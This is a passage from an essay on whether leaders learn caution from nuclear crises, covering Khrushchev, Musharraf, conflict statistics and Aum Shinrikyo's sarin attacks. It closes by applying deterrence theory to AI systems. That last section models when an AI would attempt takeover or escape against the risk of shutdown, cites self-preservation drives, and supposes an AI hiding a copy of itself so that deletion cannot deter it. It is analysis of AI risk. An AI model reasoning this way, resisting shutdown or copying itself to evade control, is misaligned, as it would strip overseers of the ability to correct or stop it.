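Cohen's later book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, examines the Soviet Union and Pakistan in depth. In November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, the Soviet government hinted that it might fire rockets at London and Paris. Cohen considers this a bluff. The invaders stopped, largely because the United States put financial pressure on Britain, but Khrushchev gave his threat much of the credit. His first experience of nuclear threats made him bolder because, according to his son Sergei, he learned that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect".

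Khrushchev issued his first Berlin ultimatum in November 1958 and another in June 1961. That October, two months after the Berlin Wall went up, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint in the city. Cohen argues that Khrushchev did not fear imminent nuclear war at any point in these crises. In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba.

President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. Khrushchev told his colleagues in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, "We started out and then got afraid." He warned them that the Americans might attack, Soviet forces would resist, and this could turn into a big war. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that neither of them should keep pulling on a rope with the knot of war in it. Two days later he agreed to withdraw the missiles. On 30 October he told Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader,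 "We were truly on the verge of war." In December he said openly that he had been frightened and that "it would have been insane not to have been scared."

Khrushchev's remarks to the Presidium are the best of this evidence, because he made them in private while he was still deciding what to do. After the crisis he had reasons to emphasise the danger. He was defending a humiliating retreat to allies who thought he had given in too easily, and he looked better as the man who had saved the world from war than as one whose plan had failed. But his private and public statements agree, and he acted as a frightened man would, so the claim that he was afraid is better supported than most claims about a leader's emotions.

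Khrushchev's fear of war rose and fell during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October, the day before he agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he told the Presidium that he did not think the Americans would dare to attack, and he added a demand that Kennedy remove American missiles from Turkey. He became more demanding when he thought war was less likely, and retreated when the danger seemed to grow again. This makes it harder to tell what he learned from the crisis.

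Suppose a leader will challenge his rival whenever he puts the chance of nuclear war below 10%. Before the crisis he puts it at 5%, so he goes ahead. Afterwards he may decide that such challenges carry a 20% chance of war, and hold back without being any more afraid of risk. Or he may still put the chance at 5% but now refuse to accept a risk above 2%. Cohen's theory requires the second change, a lower tolerance for risk. Khrushchev had certainly learned something about the odds, because he had expected Kennedy to accept the missiles in Cuba and Kennedy had not. A leader who has only revised his estimate will become bold again when he thinks he has found a safer way to get what he wants.

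Khrushchev became more cautious. He did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, he stopped issuing ultimatums over Berlin, and in 1963 he agreed to a direct communications link with Washington and the test ban treaty. Cohen rejects the idea that stronger American defences forced him to stop, since nothing physically prevented another ultimatum. However, one of his main reasons for pressing the Berlin issue had been the flight of East Germans through the city, which the Wall had already stopped. American officials had also announced in October 1961 that they knew how few long-range missiles he had, which made his threats less credible. His colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, so we have less than two years of evidence that his caution would last.

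### Pakistan from the tests to May 2002

Pakistan probably had a usable nuclear weapon by about 1990, and it tested several in May 1998, two weeks after India did. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, thought open possession would make both countries careful, and said they now had no alternative but to live in harmony. In February 1999 he and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, signed a declaration at Lahore that promised measures against nuclear accidents and miscalculation.

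Pakistani soldiers moved onto mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, while their government claimed that they were local insurgents. India fought from May to July 1999 to drive them off, and Pakistan lost and withdrew. Pakistani leaders made veiled nuclear threats during the fighting, and several scholars of the conflict think that Pakistan's army expected its nuclear weapons to limit India's response. India kept its forces on its own side of the line, but its reasons are disputed. India's army chief said that political leaders wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly argued that this could not explain such restraint when the Indian public was angry and an election was approaching. He concluded that fear of escalation must have been the main cause. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, cite this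 disagreement as an example of how hard it is to establish motives from the historical record.

Kargil is hard to reconcile with the claim that having nuclear weapons is enough to make leaders cautious. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief responsible for the operation, seized power in October 1999. In December 2001 gunmen from groups based in Pakistan attacked India's parliament, and both armies mobilised along the border. In May 2002 militants killed about 30 people at an Indian army camp near Jammu. Vajpayee threatened to invade, and Pakistan tested three missiles and threatened a nuclear response.

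Cohen thinks that Musharraf was frightened for the first time in late May. He quotes an account that Musharraf "hardly slept" and feared an imminent nuclear war. In a speech on 27 May Musharraf called the situation grave, and on 1 June he warned both sides against miscalculation. A year later he told the *Washington Post* that he had been two hundred per cent sure there would be no war, because both countries' leaders knew its hazards. Cohen notes that Musharraf had said nothing like this after Kargil or the attack on parliament.

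This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about Khrushchev. A president who wants foreign governments to restrain his enemy has a strong reason to say publicly that war is close. Cohen also counted newspaper articles and found that Pakistani coverage in the last week of May 2002 was about eight times as heavy as in December 2001. The count measures how worried journalists and readers were, and Musharraf may have been more or less worried.

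Pakistan's behaviour changed. By Cohen's figures, deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell for a decade. The Indian and Pakistani armies agreed a ceasefire along the Line of Control in November 2003, and Musharraf's envoys negotiated secretly with India over a settlement for Kashmir.

The United States had also been pressing Musharraf to act against militants since the September 11 attacks. Cohen doubts that this pressure explains much, because Pakistan handed no militants over to India and soon released many of those it had arrested. But the releases also count against his theory. Militant attacks had brought Musharraf to the brink of war, so a leader determined never to return there would have kept such men in prison. In December 2003 militants twice tried to kill Musharraf, which gave him another reason to turn against them.

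Any caution Pervez Musharraf learned did not guide Pakistan for long. He resigned in August 2008, and three months later gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 150 people in Mumbai. In May 2025, after a massacre in Kashmir, India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days.

Cohen treats China's fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969 as a third example, because Mao avoided further clashes after his own nuclear scare. In all three cases the scare came some years after the country acquired nuclear weapons, but Cohen starts counting from a different milestone in each. He uses China's first test, Pakistan's first usable weapon, and the Soviet Union's first missiles that could reach the United States, which came ten years after its first bomb test. Khrushchev issued his first Berlin ultimatum before the Soviet Union had those missiles. With so few cases, choices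 like these affect how regular the pattern looks.

### What the dispute statistics can show

Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of cases statistically, by counting militarized interstate disputes. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, looked at reciprocation, meaning that a state answers a military challenge with its own threat, display or use of force. He found that new nuclear states and their opponents were both significantly more likely to reciprocate each other's challenges. Both effects reversed as states had the weapons for longer.

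Horowitz's result is the best statistical support for the idea that leaders learn caution by experience, and it counts against the idea that owning the bomb is enough to make them cautious. But some of the change is in how opponents behave, so it doesn't show that the owners themselves have become calmer. It also doesn't separate the effect of experience from the effect of fear, because a state that has had nuclear weapons for longer has had more time to go through a frightening crisis. And the first years of American and Soviet ownership were also the first years of the Cold War, when the two countries had not yet settled who would control what in Europe.

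Most other researchers compare pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the likelihood of war falls sharply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does. His estimates implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

The raw numbers cannot support so large an effect. *Separation and Rare Events*, an article on statistical method, reproduces Rauchhaus's counts, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year. Both states had nuclear weapons in 805 observations, and none of these included a war. The other 454,814 observations included 62 wars, a rate of about 0.014%. At that rate, we would expect only 0.11 wars in 805 observations, so the chance of seeing none would be about 90% even if nuclear weapons made no difference. Nuclear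 pairs may be more prone to conflict than most, but if they would otherwise have fought ten times as often as average, the chance of seeing no war would still be about a third.

The enormous figure comes from how the usual model, logistic regression, handles a group with no wars. The model estimates how much less likely war is in that group, but a larger reduction always fits slightly better than a smaller one. No finite number is best, so the computer may stop at an arbitrary point. A common correction adds half an observation to each cell of the table, which gives the nuclear pairs half a war. The rate of war among nuclear pairs then comes out about four and a half times higher than elsewhere. Counting Kargil as a war, as many scholars do because it killed about a thousand people, would make it about nine times higher. Neither figure means that nuclear weapons cause war. With so few wars,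 changing the method or reclassifying a single conflict can drastically change the result.

Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to clash below the level of war. This removes the evidence for a huge effect, but a real and important reduction in the risk of war could easily go undetected in so few cases.

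They also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had nuclear weapons. They suggest that states take on wider interests after getting the bomb, and doubt that weak states rely on its protection to attack stronger ones. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that their evidence for greater aggression depends heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them in one regression. Pooling is a problem because nuclear states differ from others in many ways, so a study that compares the United States and Cuba with Botswana and Costa Rica may be measuring the effect of American power rather than nuclear weapons.

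### Comparing states with their own past

A researcher can avoid some of this problem by comparing a state with itself before it had the bomb. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, published such a comparison of nine states from 1945 to 2001. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain had fewer disputes per year after they got nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and South Africa had more. The United States had no non-nuclear years to compare. The pattern was much the same for disputes the state itself started. After adjustment for economic size, lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time, having nuclear weapons was associated with about 0.5 fewer disputes per year.

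That estimate was only close to statistical significance, and its author put little weight on it. If every state had been equally likely to go up or down, at least six of the eight would have gone down about 14% of the time. The earlier years are also a poor baseline. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) point out in *Conventional Wisdom?* that the path to the bomb is often violent. States tend to want nuclear weapons when they are in serious danger, and dangerous periods often end whether or not the state builds a bomb. Britain and France were also giving up empires they had fought over. Still, the comparison fits poorly with the fear that new owners usually become far more aggressive.

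Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to get a better baseline. For each nuclear pair they built a twin, a weighted average of other pairs that matched the real pair's level of conflict as closely as possible before both sides had nuclear weapons. If the real pair then becomes more violent than its twin, nuclear weapons may be the reason. The twin for India and Pakistan is 57% Egypt and Israel and 32% Greece and Turkey, with small shares for two Latin American pairs.

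Bailo and Goldsmith were testing the stability–instability paradox, an idea Glenn Snyder proposed in the 1960s. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting a small conventional one. Conflict between India and Pakistan did rise well above their twin's level after 1990. Conflict between China and India, which Bailo and Goldsmith count as a nuclear pair from 1988, stayed close to their twin's level. North Korea and the United States had less conflict than their twin after 2006, but the data covered only four years.

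The jump for India and Pakistan is less impressive than it looks. The conflict scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same score for deaths, so Kargil gets the same score as the far bloodier war of 1971. The insurgency in Kashmir also began in 1989, partly because many Kashmiris believed that the 1987 state election had been rigged, and the method cannot separate the insurgency's effects from those of the bomb. India and Pakistan also strongly affect any average. They account for about 2% of the observations of nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, but about a quarter of the conflict. More than half of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict.

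Rivals may also move their fighting elsewhere. The United States armed Afghan guerrillas against Soviet troops in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union had armed North Vietnam against American troops. Neither policy would appear in these studies as a direct clash between the superpowers. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. Powerful states have wide interests, so some of this conflict might have happened without nuclear weapons. Still, a fall in direct clashes alone does not show that leaders have given up their aims. They may have found a safer way to pursue them, which would be a kind of caution, but the fighting would still harm people in other countries.

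### Why lessons fail to spread or last

In a chapter of the 2022 book edited by Narang and Sagan, Bell and Miller argue that states will seldom learn the lessons optimists expect. Few people have access to information about nuclear weapons, and many of those who do are soldiers, whose training often inclines them towards offensive plans. The evidence is also ambiguous. Even the bombs' part in Japan's surrender is disputed, so a government is unlikely to draw a clear lesson from a crisis in which nobody used one. After Kargil, Sharif's government held no inquiry, largely because it feared the army's opposition and wanted to keep up the story about insurgents.

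A state may also learn that nuclear weapons make aggression safer by limiting retaliation, as Bell and Miller's chapter says Pakistan did. Pakistan responded to its defeat at Kargil by making its nuclear weapons more readily available to commanders. During the 2001–02 crisis, the general in charge of its arsenal listed conditions for using it that included economic strangulation and serious internal unrest, both far short of an invasion. Pakistan's stockpile grew from at most 20 warheads in 2000 to about 160 in 2020.

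India had started out much as the optimists hoped, with a small arsenal stored in pieces under civilian control. But a restrained country has a reason to change if its rival takes advantage of its restraint. India began to want ways to punish Pakistan without starting a nuclear war. It sent troops across the Line of Control in 2016 and aircraft into Pakistan proper in 2019. Prime Minister Narendra Modi boasted afterwards that the air force had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. He too had learned from experience, but he had learned that India could take more risks.

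The chapter is least convincing about the superpowers. The United States counted 19 accidents with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and one from 1970 to 1980. It fitted weapons with locks against unauthorised use, and both governments agreed on ways to prevent incidents at sea. The superpowers were learning, though incompletely. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. The national security adviser was minutes from waking President Carter when officers found the error. Bell and Miller attribute the decline in superpower crises after 1962 to the settlement of the underlying disputes, and point out that tension rose again in the 1980s. But leaders who had been frightened over Cuba may have been more willing to settle, so Bell and Miller's explanation is compatible with learning.

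New leaders may also lack this caution, especially if it depends on having felt the fear in person. Cohen expects successors to have shared the experience, as Leonid Brezhnev did in 1962, but that becomes less likely with each generation. No current head of a nuclear state held high office during the Cuban missile crisis. McDermott's argument that personalist leaders learn poorly also applies, since such a ruler may never find out how close he came to war.

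### What caution reveals about motives

A leader who backs down shows that he preferred giving way to running the risk as he saw it. This is most informative when backing down does him serious harm. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in full view of the world and enraged Castro, and his colleagues held the affair against him when they removed him. He would hardly have accepted all that if destruction had seemed tolerable to him.

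A leader's retreat is poor evidence of how badly he wanted to win. Suppose a contented leader holds back whenever he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10%, and a very ambitious one holds back only when he thinks it is above 99.1%. If both think retaliation is 99.5% certain, both will hold back, perhaps for decades, and an observer could conclude that the ambitious leader had learned moderation. But if the chance of retaliation for attacking some other target seemed to be only 90%, the ambitious leader would attack and the contented one would not. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see how each acted when he thought he might escape retaliation. This is why Pakistan's use of soldiers posing as insurgents and Khrushchev's secret shipment of missiles to Cuba are informative.

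The record of past owners is also a weak guide to how a leader who has not yet faced a nuclear crisis will behave. Cohen's three leaders all became more cautious after one, but they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 37% of leaders react this way. All three also believed they could still prevent a war. Cohen warns that a ruler who expects his enemies to overthrow him whatever he does will feel no such control, so fear may not restrain him. He therefore advises the United States not to threaten the survival of a new nuclear state's government in the hope of teaching it a lesson.

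If Cohen is right, learning caution is dangerous, because leaders become cautious only after coming close to nuclear war. Suppose each of nine nuclear states went through one such crisis, with a 3% chance each time that it ended in nuclear war. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 24%.

Kim Jong Un has had nuclear weapons since he came to power in 2011. His turn from threats to talks in 2018 fits Cohen's theory if Trump's threats had frightened him, but he may only have been bargaining from a stronger position. Since the talks failed, he has gone back to testing long-range missiles. Outsiders do not know whether he has ever expected a nuclear war within days, which is the experience that Cohen thinks makes leaders cautious.

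## Apocalyptic groups

Mao, Khrushchev and Musharraf each had a country and a government to lose. An apocalyptic actor is a person or group that accepts or wants mass destruction, including its own. People apply the label loosely to groups with very different aims, and threats affect those groups differently.

Some groups accept their members' deaths for a worldly goal. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, gave fighters cyanide capsules in case of capture and sent out suicide bombers. But they wanted other Tamils to live in that state. Threatening to kill a bomber is useless, but threatening to make the state harder to win might influence the people who sent her.

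Other groups expect a catastrophe that God has already arranged, and most of them wait for it. The Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, gathered to pray, and nobody needed to deter them. Such believers may turn violent if the authorities seem to be acting as the prophecy says the enemy will, so threatening them can do more harm than good.

A few groups want to cause an apocalyptic catastrophe. If their members are also content to die in it, the threat of retaliation gives them no reason to hold back. Little evidence supports claims that Iran's leaders think this way. The evidence is much stronger for Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to hasten the end of the world, although its members expected to survive.

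### Aum Shinrikyo

Asahara Shōkō, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religion with thousands of followers. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the religion's weapons programmes with the help of insiders, several of whom were on death row. The prison banned recordings and limited each interview to an hour. The prisoners could have blamed everything on Asahara, but Danzig and colleagues found that they often spoke frankly about their own guilt.

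Asahara changed his prophecy several times. In the mid-1980s he taught that 30,000 spiritually advanced followers could prevent the end of the world. By 1988 he was promising to save only Aum's members. In 1989 he decided to hasten Armageddon, but first he wanted to try to win power in the coming parliamentary election. He reasoned that a loss would be a divine sign to go ahead with the destruction. All 25 of Aum's candidates lost in February 1990. Asahara got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and he came to believe that ordinary people were not worth saving.

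By then Aum had already killed. Early in 1989 Asahara's men strangled a follower who wanted to leave. Soon afterwards he taught that an enlightened person may kill someone who is building up bad karma, because the killing gives the victim a better rebirth. In November Aum members murdered Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer representing followers' families, along with his wife and baby son.

Aum also killed for practical reasons. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto near the homes of three judges who were hearing a land dispute. Eight people died, and Japan's Ministry of Justice counted about 140 injured. Aum's chief chemist told police that the aim was to stop the judges from ruling against the group, according to a US Senate staff report published by the Federation of American Scientists. That year Aum also organised itself into ministries like a government's.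 It only partly fits the definition of an apocalyptic actor, because it wanted to rule the survivors.

### Whether fear of the police delayed the violence

Fear of the police first delayed Aum's violence and then hastened it. In October 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, Aum dismantled the chemical plant it was building and removed all traces of its weapons work, which it did not resume in earnest until 1992. On 1 January 1995 the press reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near Aum's main compound. Its leaders again expected a raid and spent the next two months destroying or hiding chemicals, equipment and papers.

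Police then planned a major raid for 22 March, as *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* recounts. Asahara learned of it on 18 March and ordered an attack, probably to cause chaos and avert the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Danzig and colleagues think he also hoped to fulfil his prophecy and seize power. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains running close to police headquarters. The attack eventually killed 14 people. More than 6,000 reported injuries, though Danzig and colleagues estimate that only several hundred suffered serious physical harm.

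In 1990 and in January 1995, Aum could hope to survive a search if it hid its weapons and kept quiet. On 18 March it expected the police to come whatever it did, so it had nothing to gain by holding back.

Fear of the police probably still saved lives, because Aum had destroyed its purer sarin in January and the batch it made in a hurry for the subway was much weaker. Nakagawa Tomomasa, Asahara's doctor and one of the chief participants, thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few years. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not deter such a group but can badly disrupt it. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, Kakimi Takashi, a former senior official of Japan's National Police Agency, says that the police could have searched Aum before completing their investigations, and that he feels responsible for their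 indecision.

Asahara cared what happened to him. He left for Germany soon after the lawyer's murder, and he hid after the subway attack. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that police found him that May in a secret alcove between two floors of an Aum building. He also used his followers' fear of punishment. Days after the Sakamoto murders, he called the killers together, and an aide read them the section of the criminal code under which they could be hanged. From then on, they had good reason to stay loyal, because anyone who left might expose the others. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, adds that getting away with early crimes emboldened the group. The death penalty might have deterred these men from their first murder if they had expected to be caught, but afterwards it helped keep them in Aum.

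Some of Aum's changes of course had no strategic reason. When Danzig and colleagues asked Nakagawa why Asahara had returned to military plans in 1992, Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's mood.

### Can anyone deter terrorists?

Most of the literature on deterring terrorism dates from after the 11 September 2001 attacks (Sin, 2024, *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*). In 2002, the Bush administration declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) identifies three arguments for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are so committed that they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" against which a state could retaliate.

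Trager and Zagorcheva answer the charge of irrationality by pointing out that terrorist groups are usually instrumentally rational, in that they rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Some also put interest ahead of doctrine by cooperating with groups whose beliefs they reject.

They answer the argument about commitment in two ways. First, large attacks need financiers, suppliers and recruiters as well as bombers, and many of these people want to go on living comfortably. Second, a state can threaten to punish them early, while success is still doubtful. Suppose a helper values a successful attack at 100 and avoiding prison at 50. At the planning stage, he gives the plot a 5% chance of success, so it is worth 5 to him, and a chance of prison above 10% is enough to deter him. On the day of the attack, he puts the chance of success at 80%, so the plot is worth 80 to him and even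 certain imprisonment would not deter him.

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend deterring people who do not fear prison or death by threatening their cause. Most groups care above all about a local conflict, and a powerful outside state can often shift the balance of that conflict against them. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines, wanted self-government for the region's Muslims. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims and threatened to withdraw these concessions if it worked with al-Qaeda. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014 and has since led an autonomous regional government. This outcome fits Trager and Zagorcheva's argument, although the Front may have had little interest in al-Qaeda's global war to begin with.

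Trager and Zagorcheva's other main example, a 1996 agreement between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah to spare each other's civilians, looks weaker now. They judged that it had generally held, but a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid and fired thousands of rockets into Israel during the war that followed. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. It seems he could be deterred but misjudged what Israel would tolerate.

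Not knowing where to retaliate is also less of an obstacle to deterrence than it seems, because many groups have known bases. A state can still hurt the cause of a group it cannot find, for example by giving money and weapons to the government the group is fighting. A state that faces several groups can threaten to concentrate on whichever does the most harm, which gives each a reason to be less violent than the others.

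Trager and Zagorcheva accept that this approach fails against a highly committed group whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, because there is then no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. They think few groups are like this, and in 2005 the only ones they named were parts of the al-Qaeda network. Threats may make such a group wait while it prepares a bigger attack, an effect they call "temporary deterrence". Aum's retreat in 1990 looks very much like this. The delay helps only if the state uses it to break up the group, which the Japanese police did not do.

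### Denial, delegitimization and a group with no political goal

*Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), by the political scientist Alex Wilner, adds delegitimization to punishment and denial as a method of deterrence. Delegitimization means attacking the religious or moral reasoning that a group uses to justify killing. In 2007, for example, Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian whose writings had guided al-Qaeda, published a long attack on its violence. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, replied with a book, so he evidently thought the criticism could reduce his support. But Sharif wrote as a prisoner of the Egyptian state, which gave doubters a reason to dismiss him.

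Aum had worldly interests, but it also wanted to hasten Armageddon, and a government could not partly grant that goal and then threaten to take it back, as it might with a political one. Aum's helpers were also hard to deter. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves, according to Bleek, and many ordinary members who worked in its weapons plants probably did not know what they were making.

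Deterrence by denial requires that the prospect of failure discourage an attacker, but it did not discourage Aum. All of the group's biological attacks and most of its chemical ones failed, and several members nearly died in accidents, yet it kept trying. These failures still limited the damage, so denial can protect people from a group that it does not deter. Secrecy also limited the damage, because Asahara trusted only his inner circle and so put a virologist in charge of work with bacteria.

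Delegitimization had more promise, at least with the followers. During the 1990 campaign many members left their communes to canvass for votes, met ordinary people again and quit Aum afterwards. But about a thousand people attended an Aum seminar a few months later, and many of them gave up their former lives to join its communes. Delegitimization could not have worked on Asahara, because he was the only authority on what his religion allowed.

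### The apocalyptic residual

Enemies of the nine nuclear states can study each leader closely. If each of the nine leaders had a 99% chance of being deterred, the chance of deterring all of them would be about 91%. With a thousand independent groups, each also 99% likely to be deterred, the chance of deterring all of them would be less than one in 20,000. Deterrence that works on almost everyone may therefore be good enough for states but inadequate for small groups, if those groups can do as much damage as states.

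In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. They may be a tiny share of humanity, but a large enough population will include some. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. Deterrence would have failed almost at once because of these actors, however well it worked on everyone else.

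If one person in ten million belongs to the residual, there are 820 such people in a world of 8.2 billion. Nearly all of them will lack the means, and the table shows how quickly the number may fall. In the middle column, the obstacles are independent. One in ten of the 820 can attract loyal followers, one in ten of those can raise the money, and one in twenty of those can find the technical skill. In the last column, half of those who attract followers also raise the money, and half of those find the skill.

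| | Independent obstacles | Linked obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Want to destroy civilisation | 820 | 820 |
| Can also attract followers | 82 | 82 |
| Can also raise the money | 8 | 41 |
| Can also find the skill | 0.4 | 20 |

These shares are invented, but Aum suggests that the obstacles are linked. Asahara had no scientific training and had failed to get into university. His followers, who included a doctor, a chemist and a physicist, gave him everything they owned. A leader who can persuade people to give up their families can often get money and expertise from them too.

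Experts have overestimated this danger before. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade, but none occurred. Perhaps very few people want to carry out such an attack, or perhaps many do but obstacles stop them. We cannot tell which from the record alone, and the difference matters because new technology can remove obstacles.

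Some people want mass death or are willing to cause it. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot who wanted to kill himself, flew his airliner into a mountain and killed the other 149 people on board. He needed no money or followers, because his job gave him the skill and the aircraft. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. He had left recordings arguing that nobody should be brought into the world without their consent. That year American prosecutors began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred for society and a wish to see it collapse.

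These crimes fell far short of ending civilisation. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman distinguish a direct attempt to wipe out humanity, which very few groups could hope to carry out, from sabotage of the measures that protect humanity against other disasters. Sabotage might take far fewer people and less skill.

A defender facing people who want to die has to keep dangerous materials out of their reach and notice their preparations. A group that needs followers, suppliers and buildings gives outsiders more chances to notice it than a lone attacker does, but somebody has to act on the warning. In 1993, people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Bleek writes that the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

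## What carries over to the goals of AI systems

Some AI researchers expect future AI systems to pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and to act against people who get in the way. Governments and companies might then try to deter an AI system as they would a hostile state. To do so, they would need to know whether the system prefers the status quo to destruction, and how much it wants beyond what it already has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses the separate problem of deterrence between states that compete over AI.

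In this section, saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that it is instrumentally rational, which does not require it to feel anything. In the threshold formula, S becomes what the system expects to achieve under human control, and G what it would achieve if it escaped that control. D is what it would achieve if it tried to escape and people then deleted or retrained it, and p is the probability that they would manage to do so.

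A nuclear state that is losing a war can still retaliate, but people who lost control of an AI system might be unable to, because they would punish it the same way they would stop it, by switching it off. The threat of shutdown therefore works only if the system believes they can still stop it.

### Why an AI system might fear destruction

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated self-protection with a system whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play when it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off.

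Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, including survival, because these help with almost any goal. If he and Omohundro are right, few AI systems would be willing to be destroyed for a goal. A threat of destruction could influence even a system with no fear of death, because destruction would usually prevent it from achieving its goals.

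A system with modest goals would have a further reason not to attempt a takeover. Suppose the chess system's goal is to play 1,000 good games, and any more would add nothing. It expects to play 950 under human control, 1,000 if it takes over the computers it runs on, and none if it tries and people shut it down. A chance of shutdown above 5% is then enough to deter it.

A system might also be cautious about risk and prefer a safe share of what it wants to a gamble on getting all of it. This happens if each additional game is worth less to it than the one before. Such a system could choose a guaranteed 950 games over an even chance of 10,000 or none, even though the gamble yields 5,000 on average.

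### Bounded and unbounded goals

Now suppose the system wants to play as many games as possible, and each game counts equally. It still expects 950 games under human control, but a billion if it takes over the world's computers. The threshold is 1 − 950/1,000,000,000, or about 99.9999%. The system would gamble unless it thought its chance of success was below about one in a million.

The table compares both systems with a cautious one that has no upper limit. For the cautious system, each tenfold increase in the number of games adds roughly the same value. The expected number of games under human control is 950 for all three systems.

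| What the system wants | Takeover allows a million games | A billion games | A trillion games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 games and no more | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| More games, but cautiously | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| As many games as possible | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9999999% |

Caution makes a system much easier to deter, but its threshold still rises towards 100% as the prize grows. The prize may also be larger for software than for any human conqueror, because a program that counts every game equally could use any number of computers, while a ruler has use for only so many palaces.

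A system with a bounded goal can still have a high threshold if it has little to lose by attacking. The system that wants 1,000 games might expect to play 950 if its developer keeps it, but see an 80% chance of being replaced before it plays any. Waiting is then worth only 190 games, and the threshold is 81%. Even a system with a 5% threshold would attack if it reasonably put the chance of being stopped at 1%.

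Developers also cannot just choose the first row of the table, because they train language models by rewarding some outputs over others, not by writing down a goal with a maximum value. A system trained this way might have a bounded goal, an unbounded one or no stable goal.

### Survival as a means

People usually value their own lives for their own sake. Omohundro's chess system values its survival only as a means of playing chess, so it would give up its existence if that led to more chess. It would have no reason to resist a developer replacing it with a program that would play the remaining games. Threatening to delete it would do little to deter it if the games would continue without it.

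Bostrom pointed out that software can make exact copies of itself, so it may not need to protect any particular copy. An AI system might therefore be able to arrange for its cause to survive its deletion, whereas Castro could only hope that communism would outlive Cuba. Suppose the system that wants 1,000 games has hidden a copy on another computer, and thinks the copy has a 90% chance of playing all 1,000 games if people delete the original. Deletion after a failed takeover is then worth 900 games instead of none, and the chance of deletion needed to deter the system rises from 5% to 50%. If the copy's chance is 95%, deletion is worth as much as the status quo, and even certain deletion does not deter the system.

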